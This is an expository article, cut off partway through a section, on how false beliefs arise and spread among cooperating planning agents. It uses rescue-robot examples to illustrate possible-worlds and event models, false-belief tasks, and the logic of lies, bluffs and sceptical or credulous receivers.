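# How False Beliefs Spread Through Communication in Cooperative Planning

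## Basic terms and a running example

Cooperative planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which several agents work out together who should do what to reach a shared goal. An agent is anything that observes, communicates and acts, whether a robot, a program or a language model. No member of a team sees everything, so they rely on what they tell one another. As a result, the whole team can end up acting on one member's mistake or lie.

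### Planning as a team

Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning*, define cooperative planning as a task in which agents that are not self-interested build a joint plan for a common goal. A joint plan is a single assignment of actions to all members of the team. In their example, a factory needs a package of raw materials from another district, and two haulage firms each have a truck that works only in that firm's district. Neither firm can deliver the package alone, so the first truck brings it to a depot where the districts meet, and the second takes it from there to the factory.

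Machine learning has a close counterpart, the joint policy. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes it as a set of rules, one per agent. Each agent uses its rule to choose actions based on its own past observations and actions. Such a team is cooperative because all its members receive the same reward.

The running example is a team of three rescue robots. Scout is fast and explores the area, Carrier hauls the supplies, and Medic has the equipment to use them. They must get the supplies across a river, using either a bridge in the north or a tunnel in the south. Carrier and Medic succeed only if they take the same route, since neither is useful on the far bank without the other. The bridge has collapsed but the tunnel is usable, so of the four combinations of routes Carrier and Medic could choose, only the one where both take the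 tunnel works. However, one of the robots believes, or says, that the bridge is open.

The robots see different things because they are in different places and carry different sensors. Some facts, such as the charge in Medic's battery, also concern only one robot. Torreño and colleagues call an agent's share of the problem its local view, which consists of the public facts and the facts that bear only on its own actions. In the model they describe, a local view is always part of the true situation, so an agent can lack a fact but cannot hold a false one. Scout might not learn that the bridge has collapsed, but the model cannot represent Scout as believing that it still stands.

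Agents communicate to fill gaps in their knowledge. If messages were instant, free and noiseless, the best policy would be to share every observation at every step, according to a 2002 result by Pynadath and Tambe that Amato cites. Real links have limited capacity, so agents have to choose what to send, when, and to whom. Alshehri, Miller and Sonenberg (2021), in *Modeling Communication of Collaborative Multi-Agent System under Epistemic Planning*, report that a policy by Unhelkar and Shah, which weighs the benefit of each message against its cost, cut communication by more than 60 percent while the team did its task about as well. But when agents send less, a robot may hold an outdated belief for longer.

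Alshehri and colleagues treat telling as an action that a planner can schedule alongside driving or lifting. In their search-and-rescue task, a robot may report a survivor at some location provided it believes a survivor is there, and the report makes all the others believe it too. The sender only has to believe the report, whether or not it is true, and the receivers don't check it. A team that follows this rule will therefore pass on a false belief as easily as a true one, even when every part works as designed.

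### Belief, knowledge and beliefs about beliefs

A belief is what an agent takes to be true. A robot's belief may be just a map entry that marks the bridge as open. A false belief is one that does not match reality. Knowledge cannot be false, which is how Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024) distinguish it from belief in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*. Carrier can believe that the bridge is open, but no agent can know this because the bridge is closed.

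A true belief is not enough for knowledge either. *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols* (Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that exchange secrets in calls, where each secret has one of two values and at most one transmission error occurs in the whole run. After a first, faultless call between two agents, each holds the correct value of the other's secret. Neither knows that value, because for all they can tell the error occurred in this call. Carrier would be in the same position if it correctly heard over a bad radio link that the bridge is down. Its belief would be true, but it could not yet rule out that the belief was false.

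In robotics, a belief assigns a probability to each way the world might be, based on the data the robot has. A false belief is, loosely, a high probability on something untrue. Robotics papers call two robots' beliefs "inconsistent" when they rest on different data, but "differing beliefs" is a less misleading name because neither belief has to be wrong. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman, 2025) gives the example of two fire-detecting robots that have each looked at their own cell of a grid, found it almost certainly empty, and not told the other. Each is now most uncertain about the other's cell, so they swap places. If they had shared their observations, both would have inspected a third cell instead.

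A higher-order belief is a belief about a belief. The standard illustration is a 1985 test for children by Baron-Cohen and colleagues, which *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) retells. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The child must then say where Sally will look when she returns. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally falsely believes the marble is still there. To answer correctly, a child needs a true belief about Sally's false belief, and most children under three name the box.

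The observer can also make the opposite mistake. *BeliefNest* (2025), a simulator for agents that track one another's beliefs, includes a version with a diamond in which Sally sees the move but the observer cannot see that she does. The observer is right about where the diamond is but wrongly ascribes a false belief about its location to Sally.

An error of that kind can be enough to make a plan fail. Suppose Carrier and Medic have both seen the fallen bridge with their own cameras, and the radio is out. Carrier, however, believes that Medic still thinks the bridge is open. Going through the tunnel alone would be pointless, so Carrier drives north to fetch Medic, while Medic drives south. The supplies do not arrive, even though everyone's beliefs about the bridge are true.

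A group can also have a common belief, which means that everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. A common belief can be false. Agents can also have a common belief while being wrong about what else the others believe, as an example by Hu and colleagues shows. A box contains the number 2. One agent looks in and sees the 2. An unseen third party lowers the number to 1, and then a second agent looks and sees the 1. Each agent saw the other look, so the first believes that the second believes the number is 2, and the second believes that the first believes it is 1. Both are wrong about each other, and the first is also wrong about the box. They still have a true common belief that the number is below three.

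### Misinformation and deception

Misinformation is false information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, though usage varies. The textbook chapter *Defining Misinformation* also includes misleading information, regardless of intention or source, and cites a survey of 150 experts in which "false and misleading" was the most popular definition. Perfors (2025), in *Information and Misinformation*, describes a narrower usage among policy and sociology researchers, who call false information misinformation when the provider thinks it is true and disinformation when the provider knows it is false. The definition that ignores motive is more practical for a planning team, because Carrier, as the receiver, usually doesn't know what the sender was thinking.

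Deception, by contrast, is sending information in order to make the receiver believe something false. Philosophers tend to require that the attempt succeed. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A lie that nobody believes is therefore not deception. In a team of robots, a failed attempt should count as well, since a robot that has tried once may try again.

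A speaker's motive does not determine whether a report is true. Scout can report in good faith that the bridge is open and be wrong. Scout could also believe that the bridge is open but announce that it has collapsed to keep the others away. If the bridge has in fact collapsed, this attempt at deception gives the team the truth. In a harder case, which the encyclopedia entry takes from van Fraassen, Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Some philosophers count this as deception, although Michael never believed that what he told her was false.

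### From a false belief to a failed plan

At 9:00 one morning, Scout passes the bridge over the river and sees it standing. The bridge collapses at 9:20, with nobody nearby. At 9:30, Scout radios Carrier that the bridge is open. Carrier passes this on to Medic at 9:40, and at 10:00 Carrier and Medic both drive north.

The example has four distinct events. A false belief *arises* at 9:20 without any change inside Scout, because the world has changed and the entry on the map has not been updated. Scout *communicates* the belief at 9:30. Carrier, which has seen nothing for itself, *repeats* it at 9:40. At 10:00 the belief *shapes a plan*.

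These are worth distinguishing because the earlier ones can happen without the later ones. Scout may be wrong about the bridge all day and never mention it. Carrier may hear the report and not believe it. Carrier and Medic may both believe it and go south anyway, perhaps because the tunnel is shorter. The false belief then does not harm this plan, but it could still harm the next one. Repetition is a separate problem because Medic may hear the report from Scout and then from Carrier, and so have two messages that rest on a single observation of the bridge.

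The false belief on the morning at the river comes from a stale observation. *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (2013), a formal treatment of the Sally-Anne test, uses a "principle of inertia", by which a belief persists over time unless there is belief to the contrary. Hu and colleagues build on much the same idea, that an agent keeps believing what it once saw as long as it has seen no sign of a change. A robot probably needs some such rule, because it could hardly plan a route if it dropped every belief as soon as it looked away. But the rule can leave the robot with a false belief when something changes out of its sight.

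A message may also change in transit. In the model of Cignarale and colleagues, a faulty call flips one value, so the receiver gets the opposite of the sender's correct value, although both have behaved correctly. For example, Scout sends "collapsed" and Carrier receives "open". Carrier now has a false belief, and unless Scout allows for the possibility of an error, Scout also has one, namely that Carrier received the correct value.

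The fault may also lie with the sender. Scout may be mistaken, because it has a bad sensor or confused two bridges, or it may be dishonest, for instance because an intruder has taken over its software. These categories overlap a little, because when Scout relies on a stale observation, Carrier is dealing with a mistaken sender. The table lists the possibilities from Carrier's side. In each, Carrier ends up believing that the bridge is open.

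| Source of Carrier's false belief | What Scout believes | What Scout sends | What Carrier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier's own stale observation | anything | nothing | nothing |
| Garbled message | collapsed | "collapsed" | "open" |
| Mistaken sender | open | "open" | "open" |
| Dishonest sender | collapsed | "open" | "open" |

Carrier sees only the last column, where the last three rows are identical. To tell whether the cause was noise, an honest error, or a lie, Carrier needs something besides the message, such as a second witness, its own observation, or an account of how Scout arrived at the claim.

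### Who studies this

Four research traditions deal with these problems. Logic and automated planning describe exactly what each agent believes after each message, usually with possible-worlds models, which list the ways the world might be and record which of them each agent considers possible. The simplest of these accounts assume that every announcement is true and that everyone trusts it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) calls unrealistic in many everyday situations. Distributed computing studies what a group can still achieve when some messages or members are unreliable, and Cignarale and colleagues combine this tradition with the first. Robotics studies agents with noisy sensors and limited radio bandwidth, whose mistakes have physical consequences. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited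 Data Sharing* (Kundu, Rafaeli Shimron and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two robots that have not shared their observations each compute a different joint plan and collide. Machine learning studies teams that learn what to signal and, more recently, language-model agents that write to each other in ordinary sentences.

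## How to represent an agent that is wrong about the world or about another agent

To plan around a teammate's false belief, a robot needs a way to represent it. A possible-worlds model can show in a single diagram what Carrier believes about the bridge, what Carrier believes Scout believes, and every further level. If the robot used lists of facts instead, it would need one list for each teammate's beliefs about the world and another for each further level.

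### Worlds, links and beliefs

The diagram contains a set W of worlds, each a way things might be. Every agent i has a relation Rᵢ that links each world to the worlds i considers possible there. A valuation V gives the basic facts that hold at each world, and one world is the actual one.

An agent believes whatever is true at all the worlds it considers possible. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, trace this idea to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. In symbols:

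(M, w) ⊨ Bᵢφ exactly when (M, v) ⊨ φ for every world v with w Rᵢ v

Here M is the model, w is the world in question, φ is any statement, and Bᵢφ means "agent i believes φ". If Carrier's links lead only to worlds where the bridge is open, Carrier believes the bridge is open. If they lead to one world where it is open and another where it has collapsed, Carrier is unsure.

The statement φ can itself be about a belief, in which case the condition applies twice. Carrier believes that Scout believes the bridge is open if following one of Carrier's links and then one of Scout's always leads to a world where the bridge is open. It is a common belief that the bridge is open if every path of one or more links, whichever agents they belong to, leads to such a world.

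Two worlds can have the same physical facts but different links. In an example by van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Bob is late for a job interview with Alice and has left a message asking a friend to warn her. He does not know whether the warning has reached her. The model therefore needs two worlds in which Bob is late, one where Alice knows it and one where she does not.

### Why the logic of knowledge leaves no room for error

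Logicians define different notions of belief and knowledge by restricting the links in different ways. The usual logic of knowledge, S5, requires each agent's links to be reflexive (every world links to itself), transitive (if w links to u and u to v, then w links to v) and Euclidean (if w links to both u and v, then u links to v). These conditions sort the worlds into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a group.

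Reflexivity excludes false belief because it puts the actual world among the worlds the agent considers possible, so anything true in all of those worlds is also true in reality. A robot modeled in S5 can fail to know that the bridge has collapsed, but it can't believe that the bridge is open when it isn't. The planning model of Torreño and colleagues has the same restriction, because an agent's local view is always part of the true situation.

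The usual logic of belief, KD45, replaces reflexivity with the weaker requirement that every world link to at least one world, which may be a different one. This keeps the agent's beliefs consistent but allows them to be false. For example, a model with two worlds can represent Carrier's false belief that a collapsed bridge is open. The bridge has collapsed in the actual world, Carrier's only link from there leads to a world where it is open, and that world links to itself.

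KD45 keeps the other two conditions, which make agents introspective, meaning that they are right about what they believe and don't believe. The Euclidean condition also requires every world that an agent considers possible to link to itself, so the agent believes that all its own beliefs are true. Carrier can be unsure about the bridge, or convinced and wrong, but it cannot believe that the bridge is open and also suspect that this belief is mistaken. A robot that works with probabilities can believe that the bridge is open and still assign some probability to being wrong.

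Both logics also assume that agents reason perfectly. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that an agent who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar would automatically know what day of the week July 26, 5018 will be. So in these models, Carrier can be wrong about the bridge because of what it saw, missed or heard, but never because of faulty reasoning.

### Events and the product update

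A possible-worlds model describes a single moment, so Baltag, Moss and Solecki introduced event models in 1998 to describe how beliefs change. The two kinds of model closely resemble each other (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An event model is also a set of points with links for each agent, but the points are events that might be happening. Carrier's links from an event lead to the events that Carrier would think possible if that event took place. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for the event to occur. Later versions add a postcondition, which lists the facts the event changes.

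The product update combines the two models in three steps:

1. Pair every world w with every event e whose precondition holds at w. The pairs (w, e) are the new worlds.
2. Carry over the facts from w, except where the postcondition of e changes them.
3. Link (w, e) to (v, f) for agent i exactly when i had a link from w to v and has a link from e to f.

Under the third step, an agent considers a new situation possible if it considered the old situation possible and thinks the event may be what just happened. The new actual world is the pair of the old actual world and the actual event.

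### The bridge collapses while Carrier is away

In a variation on the river example with only Scout and Carrier, Scout is standing on the bank when the bridge collapses, and Carrier is out of range. Before the collapse, the model has only one world, w, and the bridge is open in it. Both robots link w to itself, so each believes that the bridge is open, that the other believes it, and so on.

The event model has two events. In c the bridge collapses, and in n nothing happens. Neither has a precondition, and c has the postcondition that the bridge is no longer open. The actual event is c. Scout sees it, so Scout links c to itself. Carrier thinks nothing has happened, so Carrier links c to n. Both robots link n to itself.

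Both events can occur at w, which gives two new worlds, (w, c) and (w, n). The bridge has collapsed at (w, c) and is still open at (w, n). Scout has links from w to w and from c to c, so Scout has a link from (w, c) to itself. Carrier has links from w to w and from c to n, so Carrier has a link from (w, c) to (w, n). Both robots have a link from (w, n) to itself. There are no other links.

| World | Bridge | Scout's link leads to | Carrier's link leads to |
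|---|---|---|---|
| (w, c), actual | collapsed | (w, c) | (w, n) |
| (w, n) | open | (w, n) | (w, n) |

We can now read the beliefs from the table, starting in the top row. Carrier's link leads to (w, n), so Carrier falsely believes that the bridge is open. Scout's link leads back to (w, c), so Scout correctly believes that it has collapsed. Following Scout's link and then Carrier's leads to (w, n), so Scout correctly believes that Carrier believes the bridge is open.

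Carrier is also wrong about Scout, because following Carrier's link and then Scout's also leads to (w, n). Every path from (w, n) stays there, so Carrier believes it is common belief in the team that the bridge is open. Because Carrier missed one event, it has a false belief about the bridge and false beliefs about Scout at every level.

Before the collapse the model satisfied S5, and afterwards it satisfies only KD45. Carrier's link from c to n caused the error. According to a theorem in the encyclopedia entry, an agent whose links are reflexive in both the possible-worlds model and the event model still has reflexive links after the update. An agent with no false beliefs can therefore acquire one only if it rules out the event that actually happens. Under the principle of inertia, Carrier considers only n possible. If it had considered both c and n possible, it would have ended up unsure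 about the bridge instead of wrong.

The same construction works for messages. In the encyclopedia's example of a completely private announcement, one agent learns a fact and the others don't suspect that any message was sent. If Scout tells Medic on a private channel that the bridge is down, Carrier wrongly believes that nobody has learned anything. If Carrier instead knows that Medic has heard whether the bridge is open, but not which answer Medic got, Carrier considers both messages possible and has no false belief. An event can occur only if its precondition holds, so the message is true in both cases and lies need a different treatment.

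The collapse has the structure of the Sally-Anne test, as Bolander formalised it in *Seeing is Believing* (2014). Carrier corresponds to Sally, Scout to Anne, and the fall of the bridge to the move of the marble from basket to box. Bolander's event model for the move also consists of the real event and a "nothing happens" event, with Sally's link running from the first to the second. The update gives two worlds, and in the actual one Sally believes the marble is in the basket. A program that runs the update can therefore answer the test question correctly.

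### When Scout is wrong about Carrier

Now suppose that Carrier watches the bridge collapse through a camera that Scout does not know about. Both robots are right about the bridge, but Scout thinks that Carrier did not see it collapse.

We start again from the single world w, but the event model needs three events. In c₁, the actual event, the bridge collapses and Carrier sees it. In c₂, the event Scout thinks is happening, the bridge collapses and Carrier does not see it. In n, the event Scout thinks Carrier believes is happening, nothing happens. Carrier links c₁ to itself, while Scout links c₁ to c₂. As in the earlier example, Scout links c₂ to itself and Carrier links c₂ to n.

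| World | Bridge | Scout's link leads to | Carrier's link leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w, c₁), actual | collapsed | (w, c₂) | (w, c₁) |
| (w, c₂) | collapsed | (w, c₂) | (w, n) |
| (w, n) | open | (w, n) | (w, n) |

The bottom two rows repeat the earlier model, but its actual situation is now only what Scout believes to be the case. From the top row, each robot's own link leads to a world where the bridge has collapsed, so both correctly believe that it has collapsed. Scout's link followed by Carrier's leads to (w, n), so Scout falsely believes that Carrier thinks the bridge is open. Carrier's link, then Scout's, then Carrier's again also leads to (w, n), so Carrier is aware of Scout's mistake.

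The worlds (w, c₁) and (w, c₂) have the same facts about the bridge, so a record of only those facts could not represent Scout's error.

Bolander works through a story of the same form. John puts some chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. Mary then moves it to a box, not noticing that John is peeking in through the window, so she wrongly believes that he still thinks it is in the drawer. The resulting model has the same three-world pattern as the table, with John in Carrier's position and Mary in Scout's.

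### The trouble with fixed observers

Bolander set two criteria for formalising false-belief stories. *Robustness* means that the formalism should handle as many false-belief tasks as possible, with no strict limit on the number of levels of belief. *Faithfulness* means that each action in the story should correspond naturally to an action in the formalism, and that finding the right one should take no ingenuity. The second criterion matters for a robot because it must construct an event model for each new event without a logician's help.

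The standard event model for the Sally-Anne test fails on faithfulness. Bolander shows this with a shortened story in which Sally puts the marble in the basket and stays in the room while Anne moves it. These actions are the same as in the original story, so their event models should be the same too. But the update still gives Sally the false belief that the marble is in the basket, even though she watched Anne move it.

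The event model for the collapse has the same flaw. If Carrier had been standing next to Scout on the bank, the link from c to n would still be there, and Carrier would believe the bridge was standing even though it had just seen it fall. The modeller could draw a different event model for that case, but would first have to work out who saw what, which is most of the problem the formalism was supposed to solve.

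Bolander fixes this with edge-conditioned event models, in which a link can carry a condition and counts only at worlds where that condition is true. For the collapse, Carrier's link from c to itself has the condition "Carrier is watching the bridge", and Carrier's link from c to n has the condition "Carrier is not watching the bridge". Scout's link from c to itself needs no condition as long as Scout is on the bank. The same event model then gives the right result whether or not Carrier is watching.

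It also handles the hidden camera. Before the collapse there are now two worlds, both with an open bridge. Carrier is watching at v₁, the actual world, and not watching at v₂. Carrier links each world to itself, but Scout, who doesn't know about the camera, links both to v₂. Then the bridge falls:

- At (v₁, c), Carrier is watching, so Carrier's link leads back to (v₁, c). Scout's link leads to (v₂, c).
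- At (v₂, c), Carrier is not watching, so Carrier's link leads to (v₂, n). Scout's link leads back to (v₂, c).
- At (v₂, n), both links lead back to (v₂, n).

A fourth pair, (v₁, n), also exists, but no path from the actual world reaches it, so it doesn't affect anyone's beliefs. The other three reproduce the table for the hidden camera. This time the collapse needed only two events, and the event model did not have to encode Scout's mistake, because it was already in the description of who was watching whom.

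For the chocolate story, Bolander proves that no standard event model with two events can do this. Applied to the bridge, the argument is that only one of the two events can be the collapse, so both collapsed worlds must come from it. In the actual world, Carrier sees what happens, so the collapse event needs a Carrier link to itself. Without conditions, that link also applies in the world Scout has in mind. Carrier would then consider the collapse possible there too, but Scout is supposed to think that Carrier noticed nothing.

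To come closer to faithfulness, Bolander also adds basic statements of the form "i sees j", meaning that agent i observes whatever agent j does. Two general-purpose actions cover both stories. In the first, an agent makes a fact true, and everyone who sees that agent comes to believe it. The second changes who sees whom. The chocolate story becomes four such actions: John puts the chocolate in the drawer, John and Mary stop seeing each other, John starts seeing Mary, and Mary moves the chocolate. The rescue example needed a condition about watching the bridge instead, because no agent makes the bridge collapse.

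Putting conditions on links also keeps the models small. A standard event model needs a separate version of an action for every combination of agents who might be watching. Bolander counts 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events for n agents, compared with two when the links have conditions. For ten robots, that is 513 events instead of two. *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) allows a condition at the far end of a link as well as at its start. It proves that the resulting models can express exactly what standard event models can, and are sometimes exponentially smaller.

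The paper mainly uses these models to represent attention. An agent can be present at an event and miss information it does not attend to. It then mistakes the event for one without that information. Agents can also ignore particular speakers. If Carrier attends to Scout's reports but not to Medic's, Carrier will keep believing that the bridge is open after Medic truthfully announces that it is down. An agent may also be wrong about its own attention. In the paper's example, Ann believes that she will take in every part of a job applicant's CV, but she attends only to the publications.

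Bolander claims the formalism is robust but leaves the proof to future work. It also cannot handle stories in which someone makes an untruthful announcement or gives up a false belief. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) has a two-world example in which an agent with a false belief hears the truth and is left with no possible worlds, so the resulting model is no longer KD45.

### A robot that tracks who saw what

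Dissing and Bolander (2020) implemented this reasoning on Pepper, a humanoid robot, in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. Two people stand behind a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes with lids. They can move the cubes in and out of the boxes, and leave or re-enter the room. Two cameras next to the robot film them. Software recognises faces and body poses, and printed markers identify the cubes and boxes. When a person picks up a cube and it disappears into a box, the software records this as an action such as "A puts the red cube in box 1".

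After each action, the robot makes two copies of its current worlds and applies the change to one of them. Links for people who saw the action lead to the changed copy, and links for everyone else lead to the unchanged one. When someone asks aloud where A believes the red cube is, or where A believes that B believes it is, the robot follows the links to find the answer. It makes these updates and answers questions in real time.

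Dissing and Bolander recruited 50 people who did not know the robot and ran 25 Sally-Anne experiments. The robot identified the false beliefs correctly in all 25, but in most of them a participant had to repeat at least one action that the robot had missed, usually because a cube moved so fast that its marker blurred. The perfect score is therefore evidence about the reasoning, which is provably correct if the robot registers every action, but it does little to show how often the robot would be right if participants did not repeat missed actions.

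Dissing and Bolander also invented a test with three people, in which the red cube starts in box 1. A leaves the room. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves, and C moves it back to box 1. Then A returns, moves the cube to box 2 and leaves again. A and B both correctly believe that the cube is in box 2, but each thinks the other believes it is in box 1. The robot answered correctly without any programming specific to this test. Earlier robots typically kept a separate set of beliefs for each person, and none of those that Dissing and Bolander survey went beyond beliefs about the physical world.

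The robot can also use the beliefs it has inferred to decide when to speak. If someone says they have come for a certain cube, the robot checks whether they have a false belief about where it is. If they do, it tells them the right box; otherwise it stays quiet. It does much the same when a person reaches for a box that they wrongly believe contains a cube. This rule would also be useful for a team with limited radio capacity, since only teammates who need messages would get them. But the framework has no update that removes a listener's false belief after they hear the correction.

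The robot also cannot represent its own mistakes. Dissing and Bolander assume it is omniscient, so whatever it has registered counts as the actual world. If it misses a move and nobody repeats it, the robot is wrong about where the cube is, and in its model the people who saw the move still believe what they believed before. If a person who also missed the move then comes for the cube, the robot says nothing, because that person's false belief matches its own record. Dissing and Bolander suggest using plausibility models, which rank worlds by how likely an agent finds them, so that the robot can hold false beliefs and recover from them.

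## Lies, bluffs and honest mistakes

An agent can send a false message because it believes the message, because it believes the opposite, or because it has no idea and guesses. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, the logician Hans van Ditmarsch defines three kinds of message by what the sender i believes about the content p:

- A message is *truthful* if the sender believes p (Bᵢp).
- It is a *lie* if the sender believes that p is false (Bᵢ¬p).
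- It is a *bluff* if the sender believes neither (¬Bᵢp ∧ ¬Bᵢ¬p).

As long as the sender's beliefs are consistent, every message is exactly one of these. The definitions don't depend on whether p is true, so a truthful message can be false. Scout's 9:30 report that the bridge is open and Carrier's repetition of it at 9:40 are both truthful but false. In *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues take this idea from Augustine, who held that a person who says something false but believes it is mistaken and not lying.

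A team cannot keep false beliefs out by forbidding lies. The reporting rule of Alshehri and colleagues excludes every lie and bluff, but false beliefs still spread under it.

### How a lie changes the receiver's beliefs

The private announcements described earlier had to be true, so a lie needs a different event model. If the message "the bridge is open" has the precondition that the bridge is open, it cannot be paired with the actual world, where the bridge has collapsed, and the updated model has no actual world. *On the Logic of Lying* avoids this by using two events, one for what the sender is doing and one for what the receivers think the sender is doing.

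Suppose Scout has just inspected the bridge. Carrier knows this but has no belief about whether the bridge is open. Carrier considers two worlds possible. In w₁, the bridge is open and Scout believes it is open. In w₂, the actual world, the bridge has collapsed and Scout believes it has collapsed. Scout now tells Carrier that the bridge is open. The actual event is a lie, l, with the precondition that Scout believes the bridge has collapsed. Carrier takes it for a truthful message, t, with the precondition that Scout believes the bridge is open. Carrier therefore links l to t, while Scout links l to l, and both robots link t to t.

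Only the pairs (w₂, l) and (w₁, t) satisfy the preconditions. From the actual world (w₂, l), Carrier's link leads to (w₁, t), so Carrier believes that the bridge is open and that Scout believes so too. Scout's link leads back to (w₂, l), so Scout still believes that the bridge has collapsed and knows that Carrier believes the lie. Carrier mistakes the actual event for another one, just as it did when it missed the collapse.

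A bluff needs an event with its own precondition, but Carrier links that event to t as well. Whatever Scout's motive, Carrier keeps its links to worlds where Scout believes the bridge is open and drops its other links.

This makes Carrier believe the claim only if Carrier takes Scout to be right. Suppose Carrier also considers a third world possible, where the bridge has collapsed but Scout, going by an old observation, believes it is open. The message does not remove Carrier's link to that world, so Carrier learns what Scout believes but stays unsure about the bridge. Under this update, an honest mistake therefore misleads a receiver only if the receiver had already ruled that mistake out.

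### Credulous, sceptical and revising receivers

Carrier might already believe that the bridge has collapsed. *Dynamics of lying* (2014), the published version of van Ditmarsch's paper, distinguishes three ways to handle a message that conflicts with an earlier belief. A *credulous* receiver accepts every message, even if its beliefs then contradict each other. A *sceptical* receiver accepts only what is consistent with its current beliefs. A *revising* receiver accepts the message and gives up any beliefs that conflict with it.

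The table shows what happens when Scout sends "the bridge is open", assuming Carrier believes Scout is well informed unless Carrier has reason to think otherwise.

| Carrier is | Carrier's earlier belief | Carrier's new belief about the bridge | Carrier's new belief about Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| credulous | none | open | truthful |
| sceptical | none | open | truthful |
| revising | none | open | truthful |
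| credulous | collapsed | both open and collapsed | everything at once, including that Scout is truthful and that Scout is lying |
| sceptical | collapsed | still collapsed | mistaken, bluffing or lying; Carrier cannot tell which |
| revising | collapsed | open | truthful |

If Carrier has no opinion, a false message misleads it whatever its type. Scepticism helps only a robot that already has the right belief. A sceptical Carrier that still thinks the bridge is open will reject a true report of the collapse. A revising Carrier would accept that report, but it would also accept a lie. Which policy is better depends on whether the old belief or the new message is more likely to be right, and these logics cannot express that likelihood.

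The credulous receiver's contradiction is worse than a wrong map entry because it leaves Carrier with no possible worlds. Carrier believes whatever is true in all its possible worlds, so with none left it believes everything, including that the supplies have already arrived. A planner that checks whether a plan works in every possible world would then approve any plan. Van Ditmarsch illustrates this kind of receiver with the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which a man gesturing with both hands tells his friends he has only one arm, and they commiserate.

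*The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch, 2026) offers a milder way to hold a contradiction, using a logic in which a statement can be true, false or both. A robot that hears that the bridge is open and then that it has collapsed can mark "the bridge is open" as both true and false without believing anything absurd about the tunnel. It can remove the mark by checking with a reliable source. In the paper's example, inspired by a card game in which players may lie about their cards, one player challenges another to show the card she has made conflicting claims about. A robot team could similarly send someone to look at the bridge, but the robots would still have to decide what to do in the meantime.

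The sceptical receiver must also decide whether the sender believes the message. Van Ditmarsch describes a charitable sceptic that rejects the message but assumes the sender believes it. If Scout was lying, Carrier keeps its correct belief about the bridge but forms a false belief about Scout. A revising receiver is also charitable, in that it finds a truthful message most plausible, a bluff less plausible and a lie least plausible. But it does not accept a claim that contradicts what it *knows*, as opposed to what it merely believes.

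### The consecutive-numbers riddle

A sender can always tell its own lies from its own honest mistakes, but a receiver can't tell them apart from the message alone. It can be enough for the receiver to also know how the sender got its information, as in a riddle that dates back to 1953.

Someone whispers a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) to Anne and another to Bill. Both know that the numbers are one apart. Anne hears 2, so she knows Bill has 1 or 3. Bill hears 3, so he knows Anne has 2 or 4.

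In the honest version, Anne first says "I do not know your number". Bill infers that she doesn't have 0, since with 0 she would know that he has 1. He replies that he doesn't know her number either. If he had 1, he would now know that she has 2, so Anne concludes that he has 3. She says "I know your number". If she had 4, she still wouldn't know whether he has 3 or 5, so Bill concludes that she has 2.

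Van Ditmarsch then lets Bill lie in his first reply:

| Statement | Kind of message | Anne thinks Bill has | Bill thinks Anne has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne: "I do not know your number." | truthful and true | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |
| Bill: "I know your number." | lie | 1 | 2 or 4 |
| Anne: "I know your number." | truthful but false | 1 | 2 |

Bill could know Anne's number at that point only if he had 1, so Anne concludes that he has 1. She then announces, sincerely but wrongly, that she knows his number. Bill can work out her number from this mistake. If she had 4, she would expect him to have 3 or 5. He could not have known her number with either, so she would have caught the lie. She did not catch it, so she must have 2. His claim to know her number is now true.

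Bill can also tell that Anne is mistaken rather than lying, because he knows the rules, what she could see and what he told her. A robot can reason the same way. If Medic reports that the bridge is open, and Carrier knows that Medic has not been near the river, Carrier can conclude that somebody told Medic.

Even a failed lie can reveal information. Suppose Anne opens with the lie "I know your number". Bill, who has 3, cannot believe her because she must have 2 or 4, and would not know his number in either case. If he is credulous, his beliefs become contradictory. If he is sceptical, he stays unsure about her number but has some reason to favour 2. If she had 4, she would have known that he could not believe her. If she had 2, she might have hoped that he had 1 and would wrongly conclude that she had 0.

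### Lies about what someone believes

Messages can also concern beliefs. If Scout is unsure about the bridge and says "the bridge is open", it is bluffing. If it says "I believe that the bridge is open", it is lying by the same definitions, because an introspective agent knows that it lacks this belief. Van Ditmarsch prefers to call both messages bluffs, since both give Carrier the same information. He proves that one can rewrite any statement without such redundant references to the speaker's own beliefs, and he applies the definitions to the result.

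Lies about a third agent are more dangerous for a joint plan. If Scout falsely tells Carrier that Medic still thinks the bridge is open, Carrier could drive north to fetch Medic, as in the earlier failure, even though Carrier and Medic have both seen the fallen bridge.

A lie of this kind can also help a team. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2016) describes two friends who hesitate to go to a party. Someone falsely tells each that the other is going, so both go. Scout could do the same by telling Carrier that Medic has chosen the tunnel and telling Medic that Carrier has. Both statements are false when Scout makes them but become true when the robots act on them, and the supplies get across.

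### Statements that change their truth value when believed

Some statements become true or false merely because someone believes them. Ågotnes and colleagues sort statements by how announcing them affects whether they are true. In the examples below, Carrier is the listener and accepts what it hears.

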